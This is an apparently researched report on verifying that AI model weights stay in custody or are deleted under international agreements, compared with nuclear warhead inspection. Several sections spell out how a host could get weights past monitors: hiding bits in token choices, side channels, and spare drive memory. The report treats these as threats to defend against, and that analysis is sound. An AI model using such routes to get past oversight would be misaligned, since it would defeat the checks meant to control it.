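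The inspector can't check everything, so it matters how much a host could smuggle out between checks. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 200 bytes once packaged for sending, so about 40 gigabytes leave each second, or 1.26 million terabytes a year. If the host hides one terabyte of weights in a year's traffic, the weights make up about one part in 1.26 million. By the formula for random checks in the previous section, the inspector would need about 3.8 million checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one smuggled piece.

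That is a small number, because at 100 tokens per record the checks cover 380 million tokens, which the data centre produces in about two seconds. Crude smuggling would therefore be risky for the host, provided that the check can recognise a smuggled piece.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A more careful host would send real answers and hide the weights in small choices about how to send those answers. For example, a data centre that opens a connection to the outside picks one of about 28,000 port numbers. The choice doesn't affect the message, but it can carry almost 15 bits. The gateway prevents this by replacing the number with a random one that neither side controls. It also puts messages in a fixed order, because a host with thousands of connections could otherwise encode a lot of information in their order.

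The gateway can't overwrite the answers in the same way, because customers want them. As the previous section explained, honest computers sometimes round differently and pick different tokens, so the checker has to tolerate small departures from the expected answer. A host can use that tolerance to send a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even when the inspector reruns the answers. The time needed to leak a model is

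T = 8S / (b × r)

where S is the size of the model in bytes, b the number of hidden bits per token, and r the number of tokens per second. For a terabyte of weights and 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, T is about 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.

The table compares this with other rates for a data centre of the same size.

| Route out through the cables | Hidden rate | Time to leak one terabyte |
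|---|---|---|
| Answers that nobody checks | About 7 billion bits per second | 20 minutes |
| Answers that pass a rerun with some tolerance | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days |
| Breaking off answers and blaming faulty hardware | About 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years |

The 2.3 days is a worst case that assumes every chip is busy and the host controls every answer. But a host with a tenth of that capacity would still need less than a month. The rerun greatly slows the leak but doesn't stop it, so by itself it can't support the claim that no copy has left.

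One remedy is to remove the tolerance by having the host log the exact software, settings and grouping of requests, so that the inspector can demand identical answers. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in April 2026, which is supposed to make a large model's results repeatable with little loss of speed. Alternatively, the chips could send the gateway a shortlist of about 50 possible next tokens with their scores. The gateway would add enough random noise to the scores to mask any rounding differences, then choose the token itself. Either method would have to work almost perfectly, because even if it cut the rate of hidden leakage a hundredfold, a terabyte could still leak in about 230 days.

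Custody protects against the loss of the weights file but not against distillation. Even a perfect gateway would have to let the model's answers through, and a host could train a new model on them somewhere else.

### What it would cost, and what exists

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps at three places in a data centre:

| Links | What they carry | Cost as a share of the data centre |
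|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Prompts, answers, training scripts and commands from staff | Below 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, weights as machines load them, and saved versions of a model in training | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Intermediate results of the calculations | 0.2–1.5% |

The edge is cheap because little data crosses it. The estimated traffic for 200,000 chips is about 600 gigabits per second, which a handful of fast links could carry. Even allowing for 100 times as much traffic, Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost only $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the kind of data centre used in the calculation.

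Storing the traffic would cost more than tapping it. For the data centre with 100,000 chips, a year's record would fill hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since the host could compress the data and leave out the repetitive packaging. Even this upper limit is below 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

For verifying custody, a second layer of taps may be most useful on the storage links. Taps there could record each time a machine reads the weight files, and a read with no declared reason would be a warning. Links between chips are harder to monitor. They carry too much data to record in full, so inspectors would have to take random samples, and some are copper cables, which an optical splitter can't tap.

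Nobody has built the gateway, and the simulation mentioned earlier ran about 8,000 times too slowly for the data centre with 100,000 chips. Speed may not be the main obstacle, since other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. Researchers still have to build a complete device and have two rivals try to defeat it.

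Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* is the closest thing to a test of the parts. The engineering firm reports that a large server with a 32-core processor could hash everything on a 400-gigabit link, but only if the data arrived in packets of at least 1,500 bytes. A more compact dedicated network processor managed only about 162 gigabits per second. One server per link might be acceptable at the edge of a data centre, but not for the 10,000 or more links that some plans would monitor inside it. The firm thinks those plans will probably need purpose-built chips, and has not yet made a prototype.

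The test also leaves open whether the hash functions that kept up best would be secure in the gateway design. They depend on a secret key, which suits a device whose key the host doesn't know. But in the gateway design, the host recomputes the hashes to check that they contain no leaked secrets, so it would need the key. The one function tested that works without a key kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

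### Ways around the cables

All this assumes that the data can leave only through the cables. But electronic equipment also gives off stray signals, and a host could add hidden transmitters or have someone carry a drive out. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to whoever guards the building.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that inspectors should try to limit side-channel leaks to a few thousand bits per second rather than eliminate them. At 5,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, and a 100-gigabyte model about five. The proposed defences combine shielding, sensors, guards and unannounced inspections, and the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they protect.

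This kind of limit suits weights because they are so large, but it would do little to protect a short secret such as the outline of a training method. The cost estimate also leaves out the guards and inspectors. The survey took three weeks, nobody has built a prototype, and the conclusion that inspectors would have the advantage is a researcher's untested expectation.

### After a gap

Put side by side, the two chains of custody have matching parts that do different jobs.

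| Part of the chain | Warhead component | Weights in a data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A can holding one object | A guarded hall holding many copies |
| Seal or tap | A seal shows whether anyone has opened the can | A tap records what goes through an opening that has to stay open |
| Camera or traffic record | Pictures of the store | Hashes and times, with the contents available only after a challenge |
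| Check that the item is present | A storage probe | A check of what is in the computers' memory |
| Break in custody | A broken seal or a camera failure | An interval when a link ran without a working tap |

The memory check comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which suggests that taps able to send data into a cluster might confirm that most of its memory holds certain weights at a given time. This would show that something is there, as a storage probe would, but unlike the probe, it would provide no evidence that the same thing isn't also somewhere else.

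The chains of custody differ most after a break. Suppose the cameras in a plutonium store fail for an hour and inspectors find a broken seal. They can measure the component again and compare it with a template taken earlier. If it matches, nobody has removed it for good, and the missing hour matters much less. An attribute test would be weaker evidence. *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement* describes an American plan to follow warheads from when the government declares them surplus until their nuclear material is in storage, with signature measurements as an option.

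Suppose that a data centre's tap fails for an hour. A single 100-gigabit link can carry a terabyte in 80 seconds. Afterwards, the inspector can hash the weight file and get a match, but the hash would match even if the host had copied the file, because copying the file doesn't change it. The inspector can conclude only that the original is intact and that no copy left while the taps were working.

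No later measurement of the file can fill that gap, which is a problem even for an honest host. The owner of a warhead component can clear up suspicion by allowing another measurement, but the owner of a model can offer only its own logs, which the inspector has no reason to trust.

The inspector can at least calculate how much data could have left. The limit is the capacity of the untapped link multiplied by the length of the gap, so one second at 100 gigabits per second allows at most 12.5 gigabytes, or just over 1 per cent of a one-terabyte file. The parties might agree to ignore a gap of that length, but they would have to add up the gaps over the life of the agreement, because 80 of them would be enough to copy the whole file.

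Traffic should stop whenever the recording does. A gateway ensures this almost automatically, since messages have to pass through it and can't get out if it fails. With a passive tap, light continues down the cable even if the recorder behind the splitter has failed. Hosts will dislike being cut off, however. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips could earn about $100,000 a day, so stopping a data centre with 200,000 chips would cost more than $50,000 a minute at the same rate. A second gateway on standby would reduce the interruptions, but both sides would have to trust the switch between the two gateways.

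### Letting inspectors into a data centre

The taps themselves would require little access. At the edge, inspectors would need to see a few cables and the room where they leave the building. The claim that there is no other way out is much more intrusive to check:

- Inspectors would need plans of the building and its network, so that they could compare the declared cables with the real ones.
- They would have to examine walls, floors, pipes and power lines for hidden connections.
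- Someone would have to search people and equipment leaving the hall, including broken drives on their way to repair or disposal.
- Inspectors would have to open some servers, chosen at random, to look for undeclared storage or transmitters.

In the UK–Norway exercises, when the British hosts withheld floor plans and kept visitors on marked walkways, the inspectors couldn't identify a single diversion route. The same could happen at a data centre, where the operator would have similar reasons to withhold its network plan, since it would help an attacker break in.

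The building also holds many secrets besides the weights. Traffic at the edge contains customers' private questions, possibly including those of the host's own government. The storage links would show which data a developer trains on and how often it saves its progress. A competitor could even infer from the amount of traffic how much business the company is doing. The exact logs needed for repeatable answers would reveal how the host runs its models so cheaply, so they would have to stay in the evaluation environment with the data.

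Hashes hide most of this, but an inspector could guess the contents of a very short message. If a message contained only one token and the rest was predictable, the inspector could hash it with each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message, or computing one hash for many messages together. Hashing more messages together also saves storage, but the host then has to reveal more data in the sealed room to answer a single challenge.

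Managed access can deal with some of these conflicts. Inspectors could see the outside of the racks with the labels covered, and trace cables without learning which customer or project uses them. The host could destroy old drives inside the hall in front of the inspectors, so that no drive had to leave intact. It could also change its locks and network after a visit.

Opening the servers is harder to arrange. MIRI suggests that inspectors might sometimes take hardware apart completely, which they could do most thoroughly in their own laboratory. It estimates that dismantling ten racks would destroy or disable equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. The host might let inspectors take a power supply or a cooling pump, but it could not release a drive that had held the weights, even though drives are among the parts they would most want to examine.

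## What could an inspection show about deletion?

A host might let inspectors take away a drive that had held model weights if both sides were sure the weights were no longer on it. Warhead inspectors face a similar problem. They are not allowed to watch a dismantlement, so they have to show that a warhead is gone by ruling out the places where it could still be.

### In and out of a closed room

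While the host's staff take the warhead apart, inspectors can draw a boundary around the room and account for the nuclear material that crosses it:

material going in = material in the pit container + material in other containers + material left in the room + material smuggled out

If the last three terms are zero, everything that went in must now be in the pit container, even if the inspectors don't know how much that is. The inspectors work towards this conclusion in steps like those in the 2009 UK–Norway exercise.

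| Step | What inspectors infer | How the inference could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search the empty room and seal its other exits | No nuclear material is inside yet | The host has hidden a shielded piece |
| Measure the closed container going in | It holds an item with the agreed properties | The item passes the test but was never a warhead |
| Check people and equipment crossing the boundary | Nuclear material moves only in declared containers | A small part gets through unnoticed |
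| Measure the containers coming out | The nuclear material is in one and the explosive in another | Some of the material is missing |
| Search the room again | Nothing has stayed behind | Shielding hides a piece |
| Seal and store the pit, and burn the explosive | Nobody has put the two back together | The host defeats the seal and uses spare explosive |

Cliff and colleagues describe much the same sequence in the plans for Field Test 34 and in the Department of Energy study thirty years later. In the 1967 plan, inspectors would search the room again only after the host had processed a batch of weapons. They would also compare the total weight of the weapons with the total weight of everything that came out. This check reveals little about any single part, but it is crude. On a 500-kilogram bomb, a weighing error of 1 per cent is 5 kilograms, about the weight of a whole pit. The organisers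 had trouble keeping accurate weight records, partly because the four plants used different scales.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, has published a joint report on British and American verification research from 2000 to 2015. In the report's simplest model of dismantlement, a warhead arrives in one container and leaves in two, and five measurements could confirm the change. Two check that one container holds nuclear material and the other holds explosive. A signal above an agreed threshold is enough for this, but it shows only that some of the material is where it should be. Another two check that neither container also holds any of the other's material.

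The fifth measurement, which confirms that all of the warhead's nuclear material is in its container, is potentially the most conclusive and the most difficult. Inspectors can infer this by searching everywhere else, as in the sequence above, but they then have to define and measure "everywhere". They could also show directly that the outgoing container holds all the nuclear material from the incoming warhead. That could make the searches unnecessary, but the technology was not fully developed when NNSA published the report.

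British and American teams practised parts of this sequence at Burghfield. In 2008 they had no working information barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, performed its functions by hand. For the 2011 exercise, they built a "Room-within-a-Room" around the disassembly work, with cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals, unique identifiers and radiation detectors at the entrances. If one layer failed, another might still reveal a diversion.

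### Measuring nothing

Until New START expired in February 2026, inspectors could also use radiation checks to show that something was absent. When a host declared an object non-nuclear, such as a covered object on the front of a missile, they could confirm the declaration with a neutron detector.

Suppose a detector counts 400 neutrons in a few minutes with no object nearby. The standard deviation is about √400 = 20, so the parties might set the limit at 480, four standard deviations higher. With a harmless object present, the count might be 391 or 412. A warhead that added 300 neutrons would bring the total to about 700.

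If the object really is non-nuclear, the count will be the same whatever the host's warheads look like, so it carries zero bits of information about their design by Macdonald and Kemp's measure. The count risks revealing something about a warhead only if the host has falsely declared an object non-nuclear. A check for the presence of plutonium, by contrast, has to take its signal from the secret item itself.

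Inspectors can therefore gather evidence of absence fairly easily without revealing secrets. NNSA warns that a missing signal can give significant confidence but not proof, because of shielding and other factors. In the example, shielding that stopped 95 per cent of the warhead's neutrons would bring the total count down to about 415, which looks normal. Highly enriched uranium also emits very few neutrons, so a neutron count could miss a component made only of uranium.

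Inspectors could search for hidden material actively, by firing neutrons at the container and measuring what comes back. American and British scientists tested five active techniques in Idaho in 2010 and found them valuable. But the beams create radiation hazards that limit their use in weapons plants. The returning signal might also reveal classified details, so a more powerful absence check can lose the secrecy that made the simple one attractive.

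Secrets are also harder to protect when inspectors check that something is absent from a container that holds a secret item. To check that there is no explosive beside a pit, they have to examine a container with the pit inside, and the reading may depend on the pit as well as on any explosive. That check may need an information barrier, but a check for plutonium in a box of explosive does not.

### Filling the memory

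An inspector can't measure from outside whether a drive is empty, and has to read its contents through the host's electronics. A drive that the host had tampered with could return only zeros while the weights stayed on it. An accurate readout can be a problem too, because it may reveal other secrets on the drive. If the host had encrypted the weights, they would look like random numbers, so the inspector would not recognise them.

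An inspector can rule out the presence of weights on a machine without searching for them, by filling the space they would need. If a ten-litre box demonstrably contains 9.9 litres of the inspector's own sand, it can hold at most a tenth of a litre of anything else. Cankaya applies the same reasoning to computers. If the inspector knows a machine's capacity, proving that certain data fills it also proves that there is no room for anything else.

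Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced this idea in 2010 as a "proof of secure erasure". They had small embedded devices in mind, whose owners might want to clear out malicious code before installing new software. Applied to weights, the procedure would be:

1. The inspector establishes how much memory the device has and disconnects it from other machines.
2. The inspector sends random data that nearly fills the memory. To store it, the device has to overwrite what was there.
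3. The inspector asks for the data back, either all of it or pieces chosen at random, and sets a time limit.
4. If every answer is exact and on time, the device must still be holding the random data, which leaves room for little else.

The device returns only the inspector's own random data, so the inspection doesn't need an information barrier to hide the weights. The inspector doesn't need a reference copy of them either. A host can defeat a hash check by rounding a model's weights or shuffling its hidden units, but overwriting with random data erases the altered copy as thoroughly as it would the original.

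If an inspector fills a server that has 1,536 gigabytes of memory with 1,500 gigabytes of random data, at most 36 gigabytes remain for anything else. That is far too little for one terabyte of weights, or even for a version with every parameter rounded from eight bits to four, which would still need about 500 gigabytes.

To keep the full terabyte, the host would have to throw away at least 964 gigabytes of the random data, or 64 per cent of it. A device that has kept a share s of the data can answer k random requests with a probability of about

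s^k

With s = 0.36 and k = 20, this is about one in a billion. The inspector can therefore detect such a large deception after reading back only a tiny part of the memory.

The remaining 36 gigabytes on each server matter more if the host has many servers. Across 28 servers, they add up to 1,008 gigabytes, enough to store the whole file in pieces. Storing it there wouldn't displace any random data, so the inspector couldn't detect it by asking for more of that data back. Some of the space has to hold the software that runs the test, but the inspector would need another way to confirm that the space holds nothing else. The inspector therefore has to add up the unfilled space across all the machines and keep the total well below the size of the smallest useful copy.

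### What the proof needs

The proof depends on four conditions:

- The inspector has counted all the memory. This includes main memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, small caches inside processors, and drives. A single undeclared two-terabyte drive could hold the whole model.
- The device has no outside connection. Otherwise it could move the weights to a neighbouring machine during the test and fetch them back afterwards. It could also store the random data there and keep the weights.
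- There is a time limit for answers. It must be too short for the device to recreate data that it has thrown away.
- The data can't be compressed. A device could store a billion zeros as a short note, but random data has no pattern to exploit. If a device keeps only m bits of information about a random string of n bits, its chance of reproducing the whole string is at most 1 in 2^(n−m). If 100 bits are missing, guessing is hopeless.

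Counting the memory is particularly difficult with solid-state drives because they contain spare memory, which replaces worn-out cells and which the computer can't normally write to directly. A typical reserve is about 7 per cent, so 15 terabytes of drives might have about one terabyte in reserve. A host who could alter the software inside the drives might try to hide an entire model there. Cankaya lists evasion through such leftover capacity among the open research questions.

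The ban on outside connections is also hard to enforce by timing alone. According to Cankaya, a processor can read its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A sufficiently precise clock could distinguish the two, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network. In memory-printing, an earlier method for detecting malicious software on phones, the timer was preferably on the phone's SIM card because network delays varied too much. In a data centre, unplugging the network cables is a safer way to rule out help from other machines.

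### Tests on real machines

Amodo Design has begun to test the idea on computers. According to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, the firm started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. The firm's program wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The firm had to build its own stripped-down operating system, because ordinary systems prevent a program from taking over all the memory and may shut it down if it tries.

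A larger machine, such as a rack of AI servers, might need 500 terabytes of random data, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. The firm therefore used a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the device generates the data itself from a short starting number. The inspector can calculate the right answers from the same number without storing all the data.

This saves time but makes another kind of cheating possible. The device could throw the data away, keep the starting number, and recompute each piece on request. To prevent this, the method makes every value depend on earlier ones:

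L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value for location n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations, and ‖ joins numbers end to end. To recreate a missing value, the device has to work through the values that lead up to it. Some values are much easier to recreate than others, so the device stores only the hard ones and discards the rest.

As a result, the device has to calculate far more values than it keeps. For 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes), the first version calculated about 2,000 values for every one it kept, and would have taken 61 hours. The firm reduced both figures by dividing the memory into chunks and giving each its own shorter calculation, which still took too long for a cheat to repeat within the time limit.

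That requirement is q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the device can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number needed to recreate a stored value. The test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so q was 40,900 for a limit of one millisecond. The firm set γ at 65,536.

The margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a hidden chip that computed the hashes 1.7 times as fast could defeat the test at these settings. A shorter time limit would make this harder. The firm considers one millisecond a safe overestimate of the time an honest answer needs, because memory and data-centre networks respond much faster than that.

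One millisecond is also ample time to fetch data from another server, even if each fetch takes two microseconds, so the limit can stop a machine from recomputing data but still let it fetch a copy. As samdorey notes, the host has to wipe the whole system at once, or it could move data from one device to another before the wipe. Alternatively, it could wipe the machines in turn and keep each one disconnected until the last was finished.

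The delays reported so far are a mixture of measurements and estimates. (A GB200 tray is a server unit containing several of Nvidia's AI chips.)

| What the host wipes | Time to fill it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-terabyte solid-state drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured by Amodo Design |
| A GB200 tray, without its drives | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests with an older chip, the H200 |
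| A GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of drives | Possibly more than 24 hours | Scaled up from the single drive |
| The fast memory of a pod, a group of connected AI servers | Tens of minutes | Cankaya's estimate |

The single drive was slow because it could not sustain its advertised 4,000 megabytes a second. After writing about 12 gibibytes, it slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the 24 hours considerably, but the firm has not yet tested this. The figures in the table exclude the time needed to ask for the data back.

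The 43-minute figure comes from a corrected analysis. The original post left out part of the requirement that the device store only values that are hard to recreate, so it underestimated how long a secure wipe would take. That error is a good reason for other engineers to check the method before anyone relies on it. Cankaya's estimate is not an independent check, because it draws on the same experiments.

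The firm expects a minimal operating system could reduce the total unwiped memory in a server to less than one gibibyte, though it does not yet know how much the drivers for AI chips would add. One gibibyte in each of 10,000 servers would be more than ten terabytes, enough for ten copies of a one-terabyte model. Network switches have memory too, and the firm has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

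How much the delay matters depends on how often the host has to wipe its machines. Proposals for AI clusters mostly use wipes to supplement network taps and reruns in checking that a host isn't using its machines for undeclared work. Weekly 24-hour wipes would take a seventh of a cluster's working time, and 43-minute wipes less than half of 1 per cent. A host deleting a model once, under an agreement, could probably accept losing a day.

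Keeping the drives outside the AI servers, an arrangement samdorey wants to investigate, could avoid long wipes. The host could then wipe the servers' memory quickly and handle the drives separately, perhaps by destroying their encryption keys or by shredding the drives into pieces smaller than 2 millimetres. IBM's *SevOne Data Destruction Process* cites that size as the American government standard.

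### What remains afterwards

If a test meets all four conditions and leaves too little space for a copy, it shows that the tested devices don't hold the weights, but not that they ever did. A host could offer to wipe servers that had never held the model. To rule this out, the inspector would have to check the weights on those servers against the agreed hash and watch the servers until the wipe. Nuclear inspectors measure a warhead when it arrives for dismantlement for the same reason. Even then, copies may remain on other devices.

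A dismantled warhead leaves much more behind. In the United States, the pit stays intact in storage at Pantex, and the secondary (the part containing the fusion fuel) goes to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Cliff and colleagues report that Russia reduces its uranium components to metal shavings, turns them into oxide and dilutes it. The plutonium probably stays in storage until Russia can use it as reactor fuel.

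A state could build a new warhead around a stored pit, so inspectors have to keep monitoring the pit after dismantlement. Destroying the explosives and electronics under supervision would make rebuilding harder, as the Department of Energy study suggested, but a state that has built warheads before can make those parts again. The plutonium remains usable for thousands of years unless someone converts it into another form, and the Trilateral Initiative never settled which forms would be irreversible enough for monitoring to end.

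Overwriting weights with random data leaves nothing on the device for the inspector to guard, and the host can put the server back to work once the test is over. However, if someone questions a dismantlement ten years later, inspectors can measure the warhead's stored pit again, whereas a reused server can't show whether the wipe took place. The inspector would have to rely on a record of the random data, the server's answers and their timing.

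## Does the precedent hold when the item can be copied?

Even a perfect erasure test clears only the machines that the inspector tests. This leads to the main objection to using warhead inspection as a model for weights:

1. An agreement to eliminate something reduces the danger only if the host ends up with less of it.
2. Dismantling a declared warhead achieves this, because warheads are scarce and expensive to replace.
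3. A host can copy weights perfectly, in minutes and at almost no cost.
4. Confirming that one copy is gone therefore reveals little about what the host still has.

Suppose a host has 50 warheads, and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding and eliminating each one. On average, two or three survive, so the host has lost nearly all its arsenal. Now suppose it has 50 copies of a model and the inspectors have the same chance with each copy. The probability that they eliminate all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The other 92 per cent of the time, the host still has the complete model and can replace the lost copies the same day. The real probability of eliminating every copy would be even lower, because a host who plans to cheat will put at least one where inspectors are unlikely to look.

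*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists copying among the limits of the nuclear analogy, because copying weights faces no physical constraint comparable to those on fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that weapons need). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier work, also reports that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The objection is right about copying, but it implies that warhead inspection is more conclusive than it is.

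### How many warheads did the host start with?

Dismantling a warhead reduces the total by one, but inspectors don't know the total. In *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, Shea (2020) considers how to verify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Two of the hardest problems he lists are getting access to places where a state may have hidden warheads and estimating how much fissile material it has ever produced. Every nuclear-armed state will also have dismantled some warheads before joining, with no inspectors present.

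The uncertainty is large even when a state is trying to keep good accounts. In 1996, the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium since 1944. The government had acquired 111.4 tonnes, and its records and measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes. Poor early measurements and losses in waste may explain much of the gap. But 2.8 tonnes is enough for 350 weapons at the 8 kilograms each that the IAEA assumes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that some critics think a weapon could need only an eighth to a half as much, in which case the gap would be enough for at least 700. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has put the uncertainty in its estimate of Russia's weapons plutonium at about 8 tonnes either way.

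Inspectors can narrow such gaps by checking a state's records against other evidence. When North Korea first declared its nuclear material, IAEA inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Baker concludes that even false declarations are useful, because a state that has to report details has to invent more of them, and they may contradict one another.

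Old reactors provide evidence too. Fetter proposed in 1993 that inspectors sample the graphite in a shut-down reactor's core. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also alter trace impurities in the graphite, so the samples indicate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. Inspectors can use them to detect a false production total, but not to find out where the plutonium went.

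The IAEA also evaluates each state as a whole about once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources, such as trade data, scientific papers and other governments. A false report has to agree with the other two kinds of information to go undetected.

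Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under ordinary safeguards, and IAEA inspectors missed them. Because Iraq had come close to building a weapon, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, including undeclared sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for uranium particles. But Baker concludes that they depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

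Warhead inspectors therefore can't establish that every warhead has been declared either, and the objection overstates what they can do. But the consequences of a mistake still differ greatly. Every hidden warhead uses some of a finite stock of plutonium or uranium, so an estimate of past production gives a rough upper limit on the hidden arsenal. Copies of a file have no such limit, and one hidden copy is as useful as a thousand. Baker also finds no obvious counterpart in AI to the particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind.

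A hidden warhead may also need upkeep. Thermonuclear weapons use tritium, a form of hydrogen, and half of any supply decays in about 12 years. A state that hid such warheads would have to keep replacing the tritium, and Shea suggests that controls on it could help reveal cheating. Weights don't decay, but they are useless without computers to run them.

### Counting chips instead

The main reply to the copying objection relies on this dependence on hardware. If the file is too easy to copy, inspectors can concentrate on AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, compares chips with fissile material. States would declare their chips and where they keep them, inspectors would check the declarations, and mechanisms on the chips would help show whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run.

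The comparison works better in some respects than in others:

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Reactor fuel | Commercial AI and research |
| Supply | Sources and plants in many countries | A few advanced factories |
| Ways to detect it | Radiation, and particles from enrichment | No similar signal, though large sites use a lot of power |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium per weapon | Thousands of chips to train a leading model, far fewer to run one |
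| Change in that amount | Little | Falls as training methods improve |

Baker finds a nuclear precedent for overcoming each reason states might have to refuse such inspections. For example, states might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than the cost states already accept for nuclear inspections.

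Baker's optimism depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and on states setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. Baker also considers only rules on large training runs. Nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer had been used for, so the precedent offers little help with that part of the problem.

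*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible agreements, anyone who wanted to automate banned research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. On this view, a hidden copy of the weights matters much less if the host has no unmonitored chips to run it on. Guarding weights is still useful because it makes hidden chips less valuable. Each control can partly make up for failures in the other, although a state determined to cheat would try to hide both chips and weights.

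### Sixteen chips and a hidden copy

Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a limit that prevents training may still leave enough chips to run a stolen or hidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest limits. Its unofficial draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban anyone from keeping more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), except at monitored sites. It would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications).

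The permitted chips would be adequate for running a leading model, though almost useless for training one. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them averaged 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about five years to reach the training limit. But an H100 can have 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can hold 1,280 gigabytes, which would fit a one-terabyte model and leave room for its working memory.

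They could not run it on a large scale. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion operations per token if it uses every parameter each time. The 16 chips, running at a tenth of their top speed, would produce about 800 tokens a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips running at the same speed would produce about 6,000 times as many.

The strength of the chip reply depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A state that wanted to automate a whole research programme would need to run many copies of the model at once, so a limit on chips would slow it down greatly. A group that wanted help finding one serious flaw in a piece of software might need only one copy and enough time, so the reply is weak in that case.

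Nor does the amount of computing needed to train a model stay fixed. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year:

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

C₀ is the number needed at the start and t the number of years that have passed. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the trend continues, the same 16 chips could eventually train its equal:

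| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 500 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 55 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 4 weeks |

The trend may not hold for eight years, but it could also speed up. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Baker says an agreement should ideally update its thresholds to keep up. Each time the thresholds fell, however, more computers would come under inspection, and Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer machines would eventually become dangerous. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which they acknowledge is controversial. Inspectors enforcing that restriction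 would be doing very different work from counting chips.

Chips, too, have an undeclared stock. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would have to find the chips already in circulation, through sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, because today's stock could be enough to train a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to track and inspect AI chips, does not cover consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, or whether they could be used to break an agreement.

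Tracking chips therefore makes a different agreement possible, but it doesn't verify deletion. Inspectors who have accounted for nearly all large computing sites can say that a hidden copy would be hard to use on a large scale, but not that no copy exists.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026, writers on arms control disagreed about how much of the nuclear experience could carry over. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks that it helps explain why verification is difficult, but warns that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He expects a loop to develop:

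1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the original fear.

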